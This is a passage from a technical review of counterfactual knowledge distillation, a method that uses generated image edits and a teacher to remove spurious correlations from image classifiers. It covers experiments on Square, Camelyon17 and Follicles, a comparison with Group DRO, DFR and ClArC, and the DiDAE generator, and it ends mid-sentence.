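CFKD starts with a trained classifier, its training data, an image generator and a teacher (a person or model that can judge the true label). Each round has four steps.

1. The generator alters each training image until the classifier gives a different label.
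2. The teacher says whether the true label has changed too.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

In the CFKD papers, an edit is a "true counterfactual" if it changes the true label and a "false counterfactual" if it does not. "Distillation" means transferring the teacher's knowledge to the classifier.

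The Square dataset shows how a round works. Each image has a small red square on a plain background, and both vary in brightness from 0 to 1. The correct label is "bright" if the square's brightness is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. In the training data, background brightness also predicts the label, and it is easier to learn because the background covers far more pixels. Suppose dark squares usually have bright backgrounds, and the classifier uses only the background's brightness.

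| Image | Square | Background | Classifier's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.8 | dark | dark |
| Edited in round 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | bright | dark |
| Edited after retraining | 0.6 | 0.8 | bright | bright |

In round 1, the generator only has to darken the background to change the classifier's answer. The teacher still sees a dark square, so the new image enters the training set labelled "dark", which contradicts the background rule. If the retrained classifier relies on the square, the generator has to brighten the square to change the answer, and the teacher agrees that the label has changed. In the published examples, the edits likewise change the background before CFKD and the square afterwards.

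The new images also balance the data. Suppose 800 training images include 392 of each typical combination and 8 of each rare one. If every typical image yields one false counterfactual, each rare combination grows from 8 images to 400.

The versions of CFKD treat true counterfactuals differently. The 2023 algorithm adds them with their new label. Delzer and Bender discard them because they usually fall in groups that are already large. For example, an edit that changes both the square and the background turns one typical image into another.

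### Making edits that a person can judge

The simplest way to change a classifier's answer is to follow the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. This usually produces an adversarial example, an image with changes too faint for people to notice. The teacher would correctly mark the label as unchanged, but retraining on an image nearly identical to the original would do little to weaken the spurious correlation.

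The generator avoids this by searching among realistic images. The 2023 version uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts images to codes and back, and changes the code instead of the pixels. It keeps changing the code until the classifier is 80% confident in the new label, because an image at the boundary between the classes would have little effect on retraining.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, instead use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Their generator, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), repeats the step

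z ← z − γ∇(f̂ ∘ D)(z + ε)

until the classifier changes its answer. Here z is the current image, ε is random noise, D is the diffusion model's denoising, f̂ is a smoothed copy of the classifier and γ is the step size. Taking the gradient through D suppresses changes that would look unlike the training images. The smoothed copy keeps the search from getting stuck on small irregularities in the original classifier.

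SCE also restores the original pixels in parts of the image after each step, so that each edit changes as few things as possible. If it edits the same image again, it blocks the changes it has already used, so the second edit must alter something else. This can reveal a second spurious feature.

The diffusion model learns from the same skewed data as the classifier, but it has to produce combinations that are rare in that data. If it had learned to draw dark squares only on bright backgrounds, it might change the square and the background together. The teacher would accept the edit, and the classifier would learn nothing about the background. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the 2025 extension of CFKD, some other generators fail in this way.

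### Human, oracle and mask teachers

A human teacher sees the original and edited images side by side on a web page and decides whether the edit is valid. This takes knowledge of the subject, such as how to recognize a growing follicle, but no knowledge of machine learning. Checking the edits can still take many hours. Delzer and Bender generated four edits for each of 1,000 images, which would require 4,000 decisions. The 2023 paper offers a faster method, which places similar edits close together on a map so that an expert can reject a whole cluster at once.

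Most of the experiments replace the person with an oracle, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender, Anders and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with such data should train on it directly. The oracle is useful for repeatable experiments, but it has learned the task from better data, so its feedback may contain more information than a judgment about the spurious feature.

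A third kind of teacher uses a mask M, which is +1 on pixels that determine the label and −1 elsewhere. It checks the sign of

⟨|x − x̃|, M⟩,

the total change inside the marked area minus the total change outside it. If an edit changes the square by a total of 5 units and the background by 20, the result is −15 and the teacher concludes that the label is the same. This method needs someone to mark the relevant pixels, and it works only if the spurious feature lies elsewhere in the image. It could not separate a follicle's size from its cell layers.

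The 2025 paper compares the teachers on Square with a correlation of 0.6 between background and label. One round with a human, oracle or mask teacher improved the classifier, and the oracle helped most. A teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the classifier to chance, so generated images are not enough by themselves. But wrong labels also do harm, which makes the random teacher a poor measure of how much correct labels help. Random edits with correct labels would be a fairer comparison.

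### Choosing when to stop

Ordinary validation accuracy is a bad guide to which round produced the best classifier, because the validation images usually have the same spurious correlation as the training images.

CFKD instead uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. Feedback accuracy is 0% for a classifier that uses only the background, because every edit changes the background and the teacher accepts none of them. It is 100% for a classifier that uses only the square and puts the boundary in the right place.

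In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy tracked accuracy on balanced test data. On a set of celebrity faces where image brightness always matched the label, validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction to test accuracy. On colorectal tissue images, feedback and test accuracy peaked together, while validation accuracy peaked at a different point.

Feedback accuracy can still miss a weak dependence on the background. Suppose a classifier answers "bright" when

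2(s − 0.5) − (b − 0.5)

is positive, where s is the brightness of the square and b that of the background. For the image with s = 0.3 and b = 0.8, raising s above 0.65 changes the answer, and so does lowering b below 0.1. A generator that looks for the smaller change will brighten the square, and the teacher will accept the edit. Yet the same classifier labels a square of brightness 0.6 "dark" if the background is 0.9. SCE's rule that a second edit must change something different makes this kind of error easier to find.

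### Results with 1,000 images

The main 2025 experiment used 1,000 images per task and a correlation of 0.96 for every task except Follicles, which has a natural correlation. Delzer and Bender probably describe the same runs. The spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, and the 800 training images included only eight from each rare group. The table gives average group accuracy (AGA). For the "random edits" column, the researchers altered images with the same diffusion model but did not steer the changes toward a different answer.

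| Task | Spurious feature | No correction | Random edits | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Random edits had a much smaller effect than CFKD on every task and no effect on three of them. This is stronger evidence than the random-teacher result that CFKD's benefit comes from finding edits that change the classifier's prediction and labelling them correctly.

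Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer metastases. Images from one hospital have a pink tint and those from the other are more purple, so a classifier can use colour to predict cancer if most of the cancer images come from one hospital. CFKD removed about half of the errors. Delzer and Bender's test images came from the same two hospitals, in equal numbers for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. The result therefore shows that the classifier depends less on the known colour difference, but not how well it would work at a third hospital.

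Follicles is the only one of the five tasks whose correlation the researchers did not create or strengthen, but the size of its gain is uncertain. Delzer and Bender report 72.5% rather than 65.9% for the uncorrected classifier, which would cut the gain from 18 points to 11. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images, of which 93 were used for training. That leaves at most 24 for testing, so classifying one of them differently changes AGA by at least one point.

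CFKD also improved accuracy when the correlation was zero, so some of the gain must come from something other than removing the intended spurious feature. The 2025 paper suggests that CFKD also corrects unknown spurious features. Alternatively, the oracle may pass on general knowledge of the task from its larger training set. Comparing the oracle with a human teacher on data without a spurious correlation would help separate these explanations.

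### A pathology foundation model

The researchers also tested CFKD on UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. They either kept its features fixed and trained a linear classifier on them, or fine-tuned the network as well. The comparison method refits the final layer on balanced data.

| Classifier on Camelyon17 | No correction | Refitted final layer | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
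| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| UNI, features fixed | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |

UNI was more accurate than the small network before correction but less accurate after it. With UNI, CFKD beat refitting the final layer by only about two points, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues saw a similar difference on the Smiling task, where CFKD removed 69.6% of a small network's errors but only 30.9% of a vision transformer's. CFKD may therefore work less well on larger pretrained networks than results on small ones suggest.

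### When the data contain no exceptions

If every dark square has a bright background, there are no rare examples to give more weight. CFKD can still work, because the generator can create the missing combination.

In 2023, Bender, Anders and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities. They added one of three spurious features: a copyright tag, a brightness shift or a colour shift. As the correlation approached 100%, the uncorrected classifiers' accuracy on balanced test images fell to as little as 50%. CFKD improved accuracy for all three features, including at 100% correlation, and brought it closer to the oracle's 91%. In the 2025 paper, CFKD also worked on Square and Smiling when the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, and its accuracy on Square hardly changed as the correlation rose.

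Tissue images seem to be harder. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used a version of Camelyon17 in which all the cancer images came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other. CFKD removed 22% of the errors, compared with 52% in the experiment where 2% of images broke the pattern. The two experiments also started from different classifiers, so the lack of exceptions may not explain the whole difference. But a generator trained without any cancer images in the other hospital's colours has little information about which parts of the image belong to the disease. The background and the square occupy separate pixels, so they are easier to change independently.

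### What happens with weaker generators

The 2025 paper also replaced SCE with three earlier generators that use diffusion models. The figures are AGA after CFKD.

| Generator | Camelyon17 | Smiling | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| ACE | 55.3% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| DiME | 48.4% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| FastDiME | 50.8% | 60.6% | 88.1% |
| SCE | 78.7% | 79.6% | 94.5% |

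In five of the nine tests with the older generators, CFKD either failed to improve the classifier or made it worse. Separate measurements by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a generator may fail to change the classifier's prediction. ACE succeeded on only 3.4% of Square images, so a teacher had almost nothing to correct.

An edit may also exploit a quirk of one network, in which case it is unlikely to show a feature that a teacher could recognize. To check for this, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the classifier and tested whether the edits changed the second network's answer too. On Camelyon17, 29% of ACE's successful edits did, compared with 100% of SCE's.

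Removing parts of SCE had similar effects on Square. The full system eliminated 93.4% of errors, compared with 32.8% without the diffusion model. Without the smoothed classifier, it changed the answer for only 2% of images and eliminated no errors.

The results with FastDiME are less consistent. It raised AGA on Square from 51.1% to 88.1% in the 2025 CFKD paper, but slightly increased the number of errors in experiments by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues. They started from a pretrained network, which may explain the difference. The difference also suggests that a generator that works for one classifier may not work for another.

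### How much of the evidence concerns repeated rounds

Most of the numerical evidence for CFKD probably comes from a single round of the loop, although both CFKD papers make the loop central to their description of the method. Delzer and Bender report the same CFKD scores as the 2025 paper on all five tasks, and say they ran one round because further rounds brought diminishing returns. They also retrained only the final layer. If these are the same runs, CFKD made the classifier use the background less without removing it from the representation.

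Other work also uses a single round. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) applies CFKD to data in which one class is much rarer than the other. With 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the common one, one round raised the F1 score from 77.6% to 89.6% for smiling faces and from 87.8% to 92.0% for Camelyon17. The pseudocode in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) lists a number of rounds as an input but runs only one, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* does not state how many rounds it uses.

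The evidence for repeated rounds comes mainly from 2023 work by Bender, Anders and colleagues. On follicles, they ran three rounds with 100 counterfactuals each. Afterwards, the generator's edits to turn a growing follicle into a primordial one included attempts to remove granulosa cells, instead of only shrinking the follicle. They had no unbiased test set for this task, so they report example images rather than accuracy. On the celebrity faces, they used 500 images per round and allowed up to five rounds, or up to twelve when the correlation was 100%.

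These experiments show that a classifier can improve over several rounds, but they don't show that several rounds are better than one large round. Twelve rounds of 500 images produce 6,000 counterfactuals, more than the 4,000 in Delzer and Bender's single round. A fair test would use the same total number of teacher decisions in both cases.

Repeating the cycle should help most when a classifier stops using one spurious feature and starts using another, since only edits made for the retrained classifier would reveal the change. SCE may reduce the need to repeat the cycle by looking for several features in the first round.

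### Training on the wrong labels

CFKD depends on giving each edited image its true label. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, reduced a classifier's dependence on backgrounds without using a teacher or the edited images' true labels. They altered each training image to make a classifier favour a chosen target label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those target labels. They tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

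For an image x and target label ỹ, the altered image is the x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + γL(x′, ỹ) − τq̂(x′, ỹ) + β‖x′ − x‖₀.

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the first classifier predict the target. The third favours images typical of the target class, according to q̂, an estimate of that class's image distribution. The last keeps the number of changed pixels low. The weights γ, τ and β balance the terms.

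The table shows results on Waterbirds for a pretrained ResNet-50. The two adversarial methods limit the size of the change in different ways.

| Training images | Labels | Test accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial, limit on total change | Target | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial, limit on change per pixel | Target | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Simple counterfactuals | Target | 88.6% | 63.0% |
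| Plausible counterfactuals | Target | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ordinary training but lowered test accuracy by one point. The resulting worst-group accuracy is still well below the 91.1% that Izmailov and colleagues reached by refitting the final layer, although their method needs labels for the backgrounds. Sadiku and colleagues also ran tests on photographs of large and small dogs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, but they report an advantage over ordinary training only for Waterbirds.

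An earlier experiment helps explain how a classifier can learn from such labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made tiny changes to images so that a classifier would predict a different class, then trained a new classifier on the changed images with that class as the label. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier was accurate on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the changes contain real features of the target class that people cannot see.

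The changes in Sadiku and colleagues' images are also tiny, and the paper magnifies them 40 times to make them visible. The target labels are drawn at random, so with two classes about half of them are correct. Under the paper's formal definition every target must be wrong, but in its description of the experiment the targets are uniformly random. With random targets, only the small change predicts the training label, not the visible bird or the visible background.

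CFKD's edits are large enough to see, and many change only the spurious feature. Using target labels for these edits would be very harmful. For example, we could add to the 800 Square images described earlier one edited copy of each of the 784 typical images, changing only the background from bright to dark or from dark to bright.

| Training set | Labels that match the background rule | Labels that match the square |
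|---|---|---|
| 800 originals | 98% | 100% |
| With edits, true labels | 49.5% | 100% |
| With edits, target labels | 99% | 50.5% |

The edits make the background useless as a predictor when they carry true labels, but with target labels they reinforce the background rule and make the square useless. The two findings are compatible because target labels can work when a faint change carries real features of the target class, but not when a visible edit changes only the background.

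The random teacher's failure also fits this account. Sadiku and colleagues' labels always agree with the change made to the image, so a classifier can learn from it. A random teacher's decisions are unrelated to what the generator changed, and the edits are too large for the classifier to ignore.

It is harder to explain why plausible counterfactuals reduced the dependence on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary Waterbirds networks learn features of the bird, so the changes can include those features. But the networks also use the background, so the changes could include that too. This may be why the other three kinds of altered image gave lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

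The limit on changed pixels is one possible explanation, since altering a few pixels may affect a bird more than a whole background. The plausibility term is a less obvious possibility, because a typical landbird in this dataset stands on land, so an estimate of what is typical should also favour the usual background. Sadiku and colleagues did not test the two terms separately on Waterbirds. They also did not compare true and target labels on the same altered images, which would show directly how much the choice of label matters.

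## A 2026 comparison with reweighting, projection and gradient penalties

CFKD requires an image generator, thousands of edits and a teacher to check them. Someone who can label the spurious feature in the training images can use methods that require fewer resources. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four of these methods, using all five to correct the same biased classifiers.

### Four methods that use labels for the spurious feature

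Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, sorts the training images into groups by class and spurious feature and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Its objective is to

minimize max_g [R_g(f) + C/√n_g],

where R_g is the average training loss on group g, n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant chosen by tuning. The second term gives priority to small groups, which a network is more likely to overfit. With C = 1, it adds 0.05 for a group of 392 images and 0.35 for a group of 8. The method also needs strong regularization, because a network that memorizes every training image has almost no loss on any group. On celebrity faces, Group DRO had a worst group accuracy (WGA) of 41.1% with standard settings, the same as ordinary training, but 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights. The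 smallest group in that dataset had 1,387 images.

Kirichenko and colleagues refit the final layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common, a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They found that it works much better when the network has not already trained on those images.

The other two methods look for a direction v in the representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained a linear classifier to separate images with the feature from images without it, and used its weights as the direction. A simpler choice is the average representation of images with the feature minus the average for images without it. All the images should come from one class, or the direction will also include differences between the classes. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to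 Safety*, tested both choices by adding a spurious feature to images and measuring how the representation changed. The difference of averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, compared with below 0.6 for linear classifier weights.

P-ClArC, the projection method from Anders and colleagues, gives every image the same value along this direction. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces the representation a with

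a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where z is the average representation of images without the feature. Suppose the representation is (s, b), for the animal's shape and the background, and the classifier answers "cow" when s + 2b is positive. With v = (0, 1) and b = −1 in z, every photograph gets a background of −1. Cows then score −1 and camels −3, so the classifier calls both "camel" until someone retrains the later layers. Retraining is unnecessary in the case P-ClArC was designed for, where an artifact such as a watermark appears in only one class and the classifier already handles images without it.

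RR-ClArC, from Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the representation alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_main + λ(∇f(a) · v)².

In the same example, the gradient is (1, 2), so the squared term is 4, and it reaches zero when the background has no weight. This penalty discourages only one direction, so the classifier can keep using other features that an editor left unchanged, all of which gradient supervision would discourage. The layers that compute the representation stay frozen because the network could otherwise move the background to a different direction.

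All four methods need labels for the spurious feature. Group DRO needs a label for every training image, DFR needs enough to fill a balanced set, and the ClArC methods need them for a representative sample from one class. Delzer and Bender also used these labels on the validation images to choose settings. CFKD needs no such labels, but its teacher in this comparison was an oracle trained on data with groups of equal size.

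### The design

Delzer and Bender used the five image tasks from the CFKD experiments and trained one small network from scratch for each setting. Every task except Follicles has a symmetric and an asymmetric version with 1,000 images.

| Images | Class A, feature absent | Class A, feature present | Class B, feature absent | Class B, feature present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training | 392 | 8 | 8 | 392 |
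| Symmetric, validation | 98 | 2 | 2 | 98 |
| Asymmetric, training | 200 | 200 | 392 | 8 |
| Asymmetric, validation | 50 | 50 | 98 | 2 |

In asymmetric Camelyon17, for example, the healthy images come equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancer images come from one of them. A rule that uses only the spurious feature correctly classifies 98% of images in a symmetric version and 74% in an asymmetric one.

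The test sets for Square, Smiling and Camelyon17 have groups of equal size and contain between 1,600 and 19,400 images. The Blond test set is unbalanced, with 165 images in its smallest group, and the Follicles test set has only about 150 images in total.

### Results with true labels

The table gives average group accuracy (AGA).

| Setting | No correction | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
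|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | **92.4%** |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
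| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | **81.3%** |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | **81.8%** | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Mean | 64.7% | **84.1%** | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% |

CFKD has the best AGA in six of the nine settings. Its advantage is clearest on Blond, where the spurious feature is gender and no other method gained more than 2.4 points. Each setting has only one starting classifier, so differences of a point or two mean little.

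CFKD does less well on WGA, where it comes first in four settings and RR-ClArC in three. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD's WGA is 45.9%, compared with 53.9% for Group DRO, 62.6% for P-ClArC and 68.7% for RR-ClArC.

DFR probably does worse here than it could. Delzer and Bender had no spare images, so they reused eight training images per group. On most tasks the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. They also fine-tuned the existing final layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues discard it and fit a new one. DFR raised AGA by 10 points on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

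### The failure on asymmetric Camelyon17

CFKD left AGA at 75.4% on asymmetric Camelyon17 and lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR raised them to 81.8% and 60.5%.

Delzer and Bender suspect that the counterfactuals were poor, since the later retraining step is simple, but they could not confirm this. The edits looked realistic to them, and some changed the cell structure while others changed mainly the colour. But only a pathologist can judge whether an edited image still shows cancer, and there is no reference for what a correct edit should look like. They tried several settings, but a full search would have taken too much computation.

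DFR also changed only the final layer, and it succeeded, so the network's existing features could support a better classifier. The fault therefore probably lies in the edited images, the oracle's labels for them or the choice of when to stop training.

RR-ClArC also failed in this setting, although P-ClArC did well with a direction computed from the same data. A shortage of images is unlikely to explain the failure, since the healthy class has 200 training images from each hospital.

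### Replacing the labels with clusters

People rarely have labels for a spurious feature, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy records which pixels or internal features influenced the classifier's answer for each image, then groups images with similar patterns of influence. Ideally, one group contains the images where the answer depended on the background, and another contains those where it depended on the animal.

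Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which feature they were looking for. Even so, they obtained usable labels in only five of the nine settings. The images of blond hair tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender, and some Camelyon17 images clustered by a black bar across the picture.

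The next table shows AGA with true labels, then with SpRAy labels.

| Setting | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 52.1% → 52.1% | 61.3% → 64.2% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
| Square, asymmetric | 73.9% → 68.8% | 77.1% → 76.8% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% → 54.0% | 56.3% → 59.6% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
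| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% → 77.5% | 81.0% → 77.0% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% → 76.1% | 79.2% → 73.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

AGA fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On Follicles, RR-ClArC scored below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. Some of the labels were very poor. On Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in one of the rare groups belonged there.

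Other researchers have found similar problems. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) reports that methods for inferring groups struggle to find subtle spurious correlations, and that even a small fraction of noisy labels harms group-robust training. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested three kinds of explanation, including the kind SpRAy uses, when the user does not know what the spurious signal is.

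On symmetric Square, RR-ClArC's AGA rose by seven points even though SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images. The way Delzer and Bender chose among candidate classifiers is a more likely cause of this rise than the label errors.

### Choosing a classifier with two validation images

For every method except CFKD, they kept the classifier with the highest AGA on the validation images. In a symmetric version, this choice depends mostly on four validation images, two from each rare group. A mistake on one of these lowers AGA by 12.5 points, while a mistake on one of the 196 other images lowers it by about a quarter of a point.

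P-ClArC has 52 combinations of layer, class and type of direction to try, so some are likely to do well by luck. If each classifier were right half the time on the rare groups, about three of the 52 would label all four images correctly by chance. A much better classifier, with 80% accuracy on those groups, would label all four correctly only 41% of the time.

The validation score can be misleading. The uncorrected classifier for symmetric Camelyon17 labelled both validation images from one rare group correctly and both from the other incorrectly, for a validation AGA of 75.0%, but its test AGA was only 55.3%.

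The same problem affected the corrected classifiers:

- On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC's validation score was highest with the projection at layer 1, but its test score was highest at layer 6.
- On Follicles, which has more validation images, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the chosen direction. The other type of direction, with the same settings otherwise, would have given 81.1%.
- On Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 best candidates by validation score would have roughly matched the 68.7% it reached with true labels. The chosen candidate scored 57.0%, because some of the rare validation images had the wrong labels.

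The risk of picking a classifier that did well by chance is especially high for RR-ClArC, because small changes in its settings can greatly change the result and Delzer and Bender searched penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. The risk is lower for Group DRO and DFR, which have fewer settings to tune.

CFKD avoids this problem by using feedback accuracy, which here draws on up to 800 teacher judgments, four for each of the 200 validation images. Part of CFKD's lead may therefore come from better selection rather than better training. Choosing every method's settings with a large balanced validation set would separate the two effects. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field already use group-labelled data for tuning, and the standard benchmarks have many more examples from rare groups.

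### How independent the comparison is

Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but Bender led the development of CFKD, and both co-wrote the 2025 CFKD paper, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The two papers report the same CFKD scores on the four symmetric tasks and Follicles, so these scores are not a new replication. The scores for Group DRO and P-ClArC also match.

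DFR's scores differ on four of the five tasks.

| DFR | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| 2026 study | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 82.7% |

The 2026 study does not explain these changes, which are as large as nine points in either direction. On Follicles, they shrink CFKD's lead over DFR from 10.6 points to 1.2. RR-ClArC's score on Square also differs, but only by one point.

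The new evidence about CFKD is in the four asymmetric settings, where it came first twice and second once, and failed once. Its mean AGA there was 85.2%, compared with 81.7% for RR-ClArC, a smaller lead than in the full table.

According to Delzer and Bender, existing benchmark suites include neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC. Outside evaluations of Group DRO are easier to find. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen (2025) used counterfactual images to examine classifiers trained with Group DRO and two other robust training methods, and found a reduction in spurious correlations.

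## Editing the features of foundation models

Generating the images is the slowest part of CFKD. SCE takes about 50 seconds to make each counterfactual because it has to compute gradients through a diffusion model repeatedly. In January 2026, Sidney Bender and Marco Morik proposed a faster generator, DiDAE, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. DiDAE uses a foundation model, which is a large pretrained network that people reuse for many tasks. It edits the vector that the foundation model computes from an image, then turns the edited vector back into an image. Bender, Morik and four colleagues revised the method in October in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*.

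### Moving one coefficient

The foundation model Φ stays frozen throughout and turns an image x into a vector z = Φ(x). A dictionary supplies directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 and a rule for calculating how much of each direction an image contains. These amounts are the coefficients cₖ, so that

z ≈ z̄ + Σ cₖvₖ,

where z̄ is the average vector. An edit changes one coefficient:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ.

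The new value c′ₖ is the largest or smallest that the coefficient takes on the validation images. Suppose the coefficient for background brightness runs from −2 to 3, and an image has a coefficient of 2.5. To darken the background, DiDAE subtracts 4.5vₖ. The January version could reverse the coefficient's sign instead, which would give −2.5, a value that no validation image has. Reversing the sign would also barely change an image whose coefficient was near zero.

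A diffusion decoder, trained to reconstruct images from their vectors, turns the edited vector into an image. The vector leaves out details such as pose and texture, so DiDAE first recovers the noise that the decoder would turn back into the original image. It then runs the decoder on the same noise with the edited vector. The process requires no gradients or search.

DiDAE targets a particular classifier by approximating it with a linear function of the vector z, P(z) = w·z + b. Changing the coefficient cₖ to c′ₖ changes P by (c′ₖ − cₖ)w·vₖ, so the sign of w·vₖ determines whether to raise or lower cₖ.

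### Three kinds of dictionary

If people have labelled the features of interest, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. With the centred vectors in the rows of Z and the labels in S, it chooses the directions Ω that

minimize ‖ZΩ − S‖², subject to ΩᵀΩ = I.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses no labels and finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. On the Square images, it found separate directions for the square's brightness and the background's brightness, but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. Variance alone does not determine which directions a person would find meaningful.

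Perpendicular directions cannot outnumber the dimensions of the vector. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a larger dictionary and describing each vector with only a few of its entries. Its training objective is to

minimize ‖Z − CΩᵀ‖², with at most K non-zero coefficients in each row of C.

The researchers tested this on images that each show about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Although the vectors had only 512 dimensions, setting one coefficient to zero removed one number and left the others in place in the researchers' examples. A sparse autoencoder can also use one direction to detect a feature and another to change it, which CSIB's removal step cannot do.

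The dictionary determines how much prior information the method needs. The main tests on Square and on blond hair used Procrustes dictionaries built from labels that included the spurious feature. Those tests show whether the edits can repair a classifier, but not whether DiDAE can discover an unknown shortcut.

### Finding the directions a classifier uses

A public sparse autoencoder for CLIP, a foundation model trained to match images with captions, has 6,144 directions. DiDAE ranks them for a given classifier in four steps.

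1. Approximate the classifier with a linear function of the dictionary coefficients, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The directions with non-zero weights are the candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, move the coefficient to the edge of its range. Skip the edit if the approximation would give the same answer as before.
3. Decode the remaining edits and show the images to the real classifier.
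4. Count a verified flip if the classifier changes its answer and the new image, when encoded again, has a coefficient that moved the intended way.

Steps 3 and 4 can change the ranking considerably. In a task separating fireboats from lifeboats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" changed the approximation's answer 309 times but had only four verified flips. A water-jet direction changed it 444 times and had 92 verified flips. The researchers had planted the water jet as a shortcut, and it ranked first. This was an easy test, though, because they had used that same dictionary direction to select the training images. A natural shortcut might not match a single dictionary direction as closely.

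A second task, telling freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, had no planted spurious feature. The classifier was a linear layer on the features of DINOv3, another foundation model. The CLIP direction with the most verified flips was named "bin". Its edits changed the body of the car, so the paper's first author, acting as teacher, accepted it as valid evidence. Train tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The edited pictures showed that the tracks direction stood for a view down receding rails, and adding this view could change the classifier's answer from "passenger car" to "freight car".

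One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised average group accuracy (AGA) from 96.4% to 97.2%. The researchers report such changes as Gain, the share of the remaining error that a correction removes:

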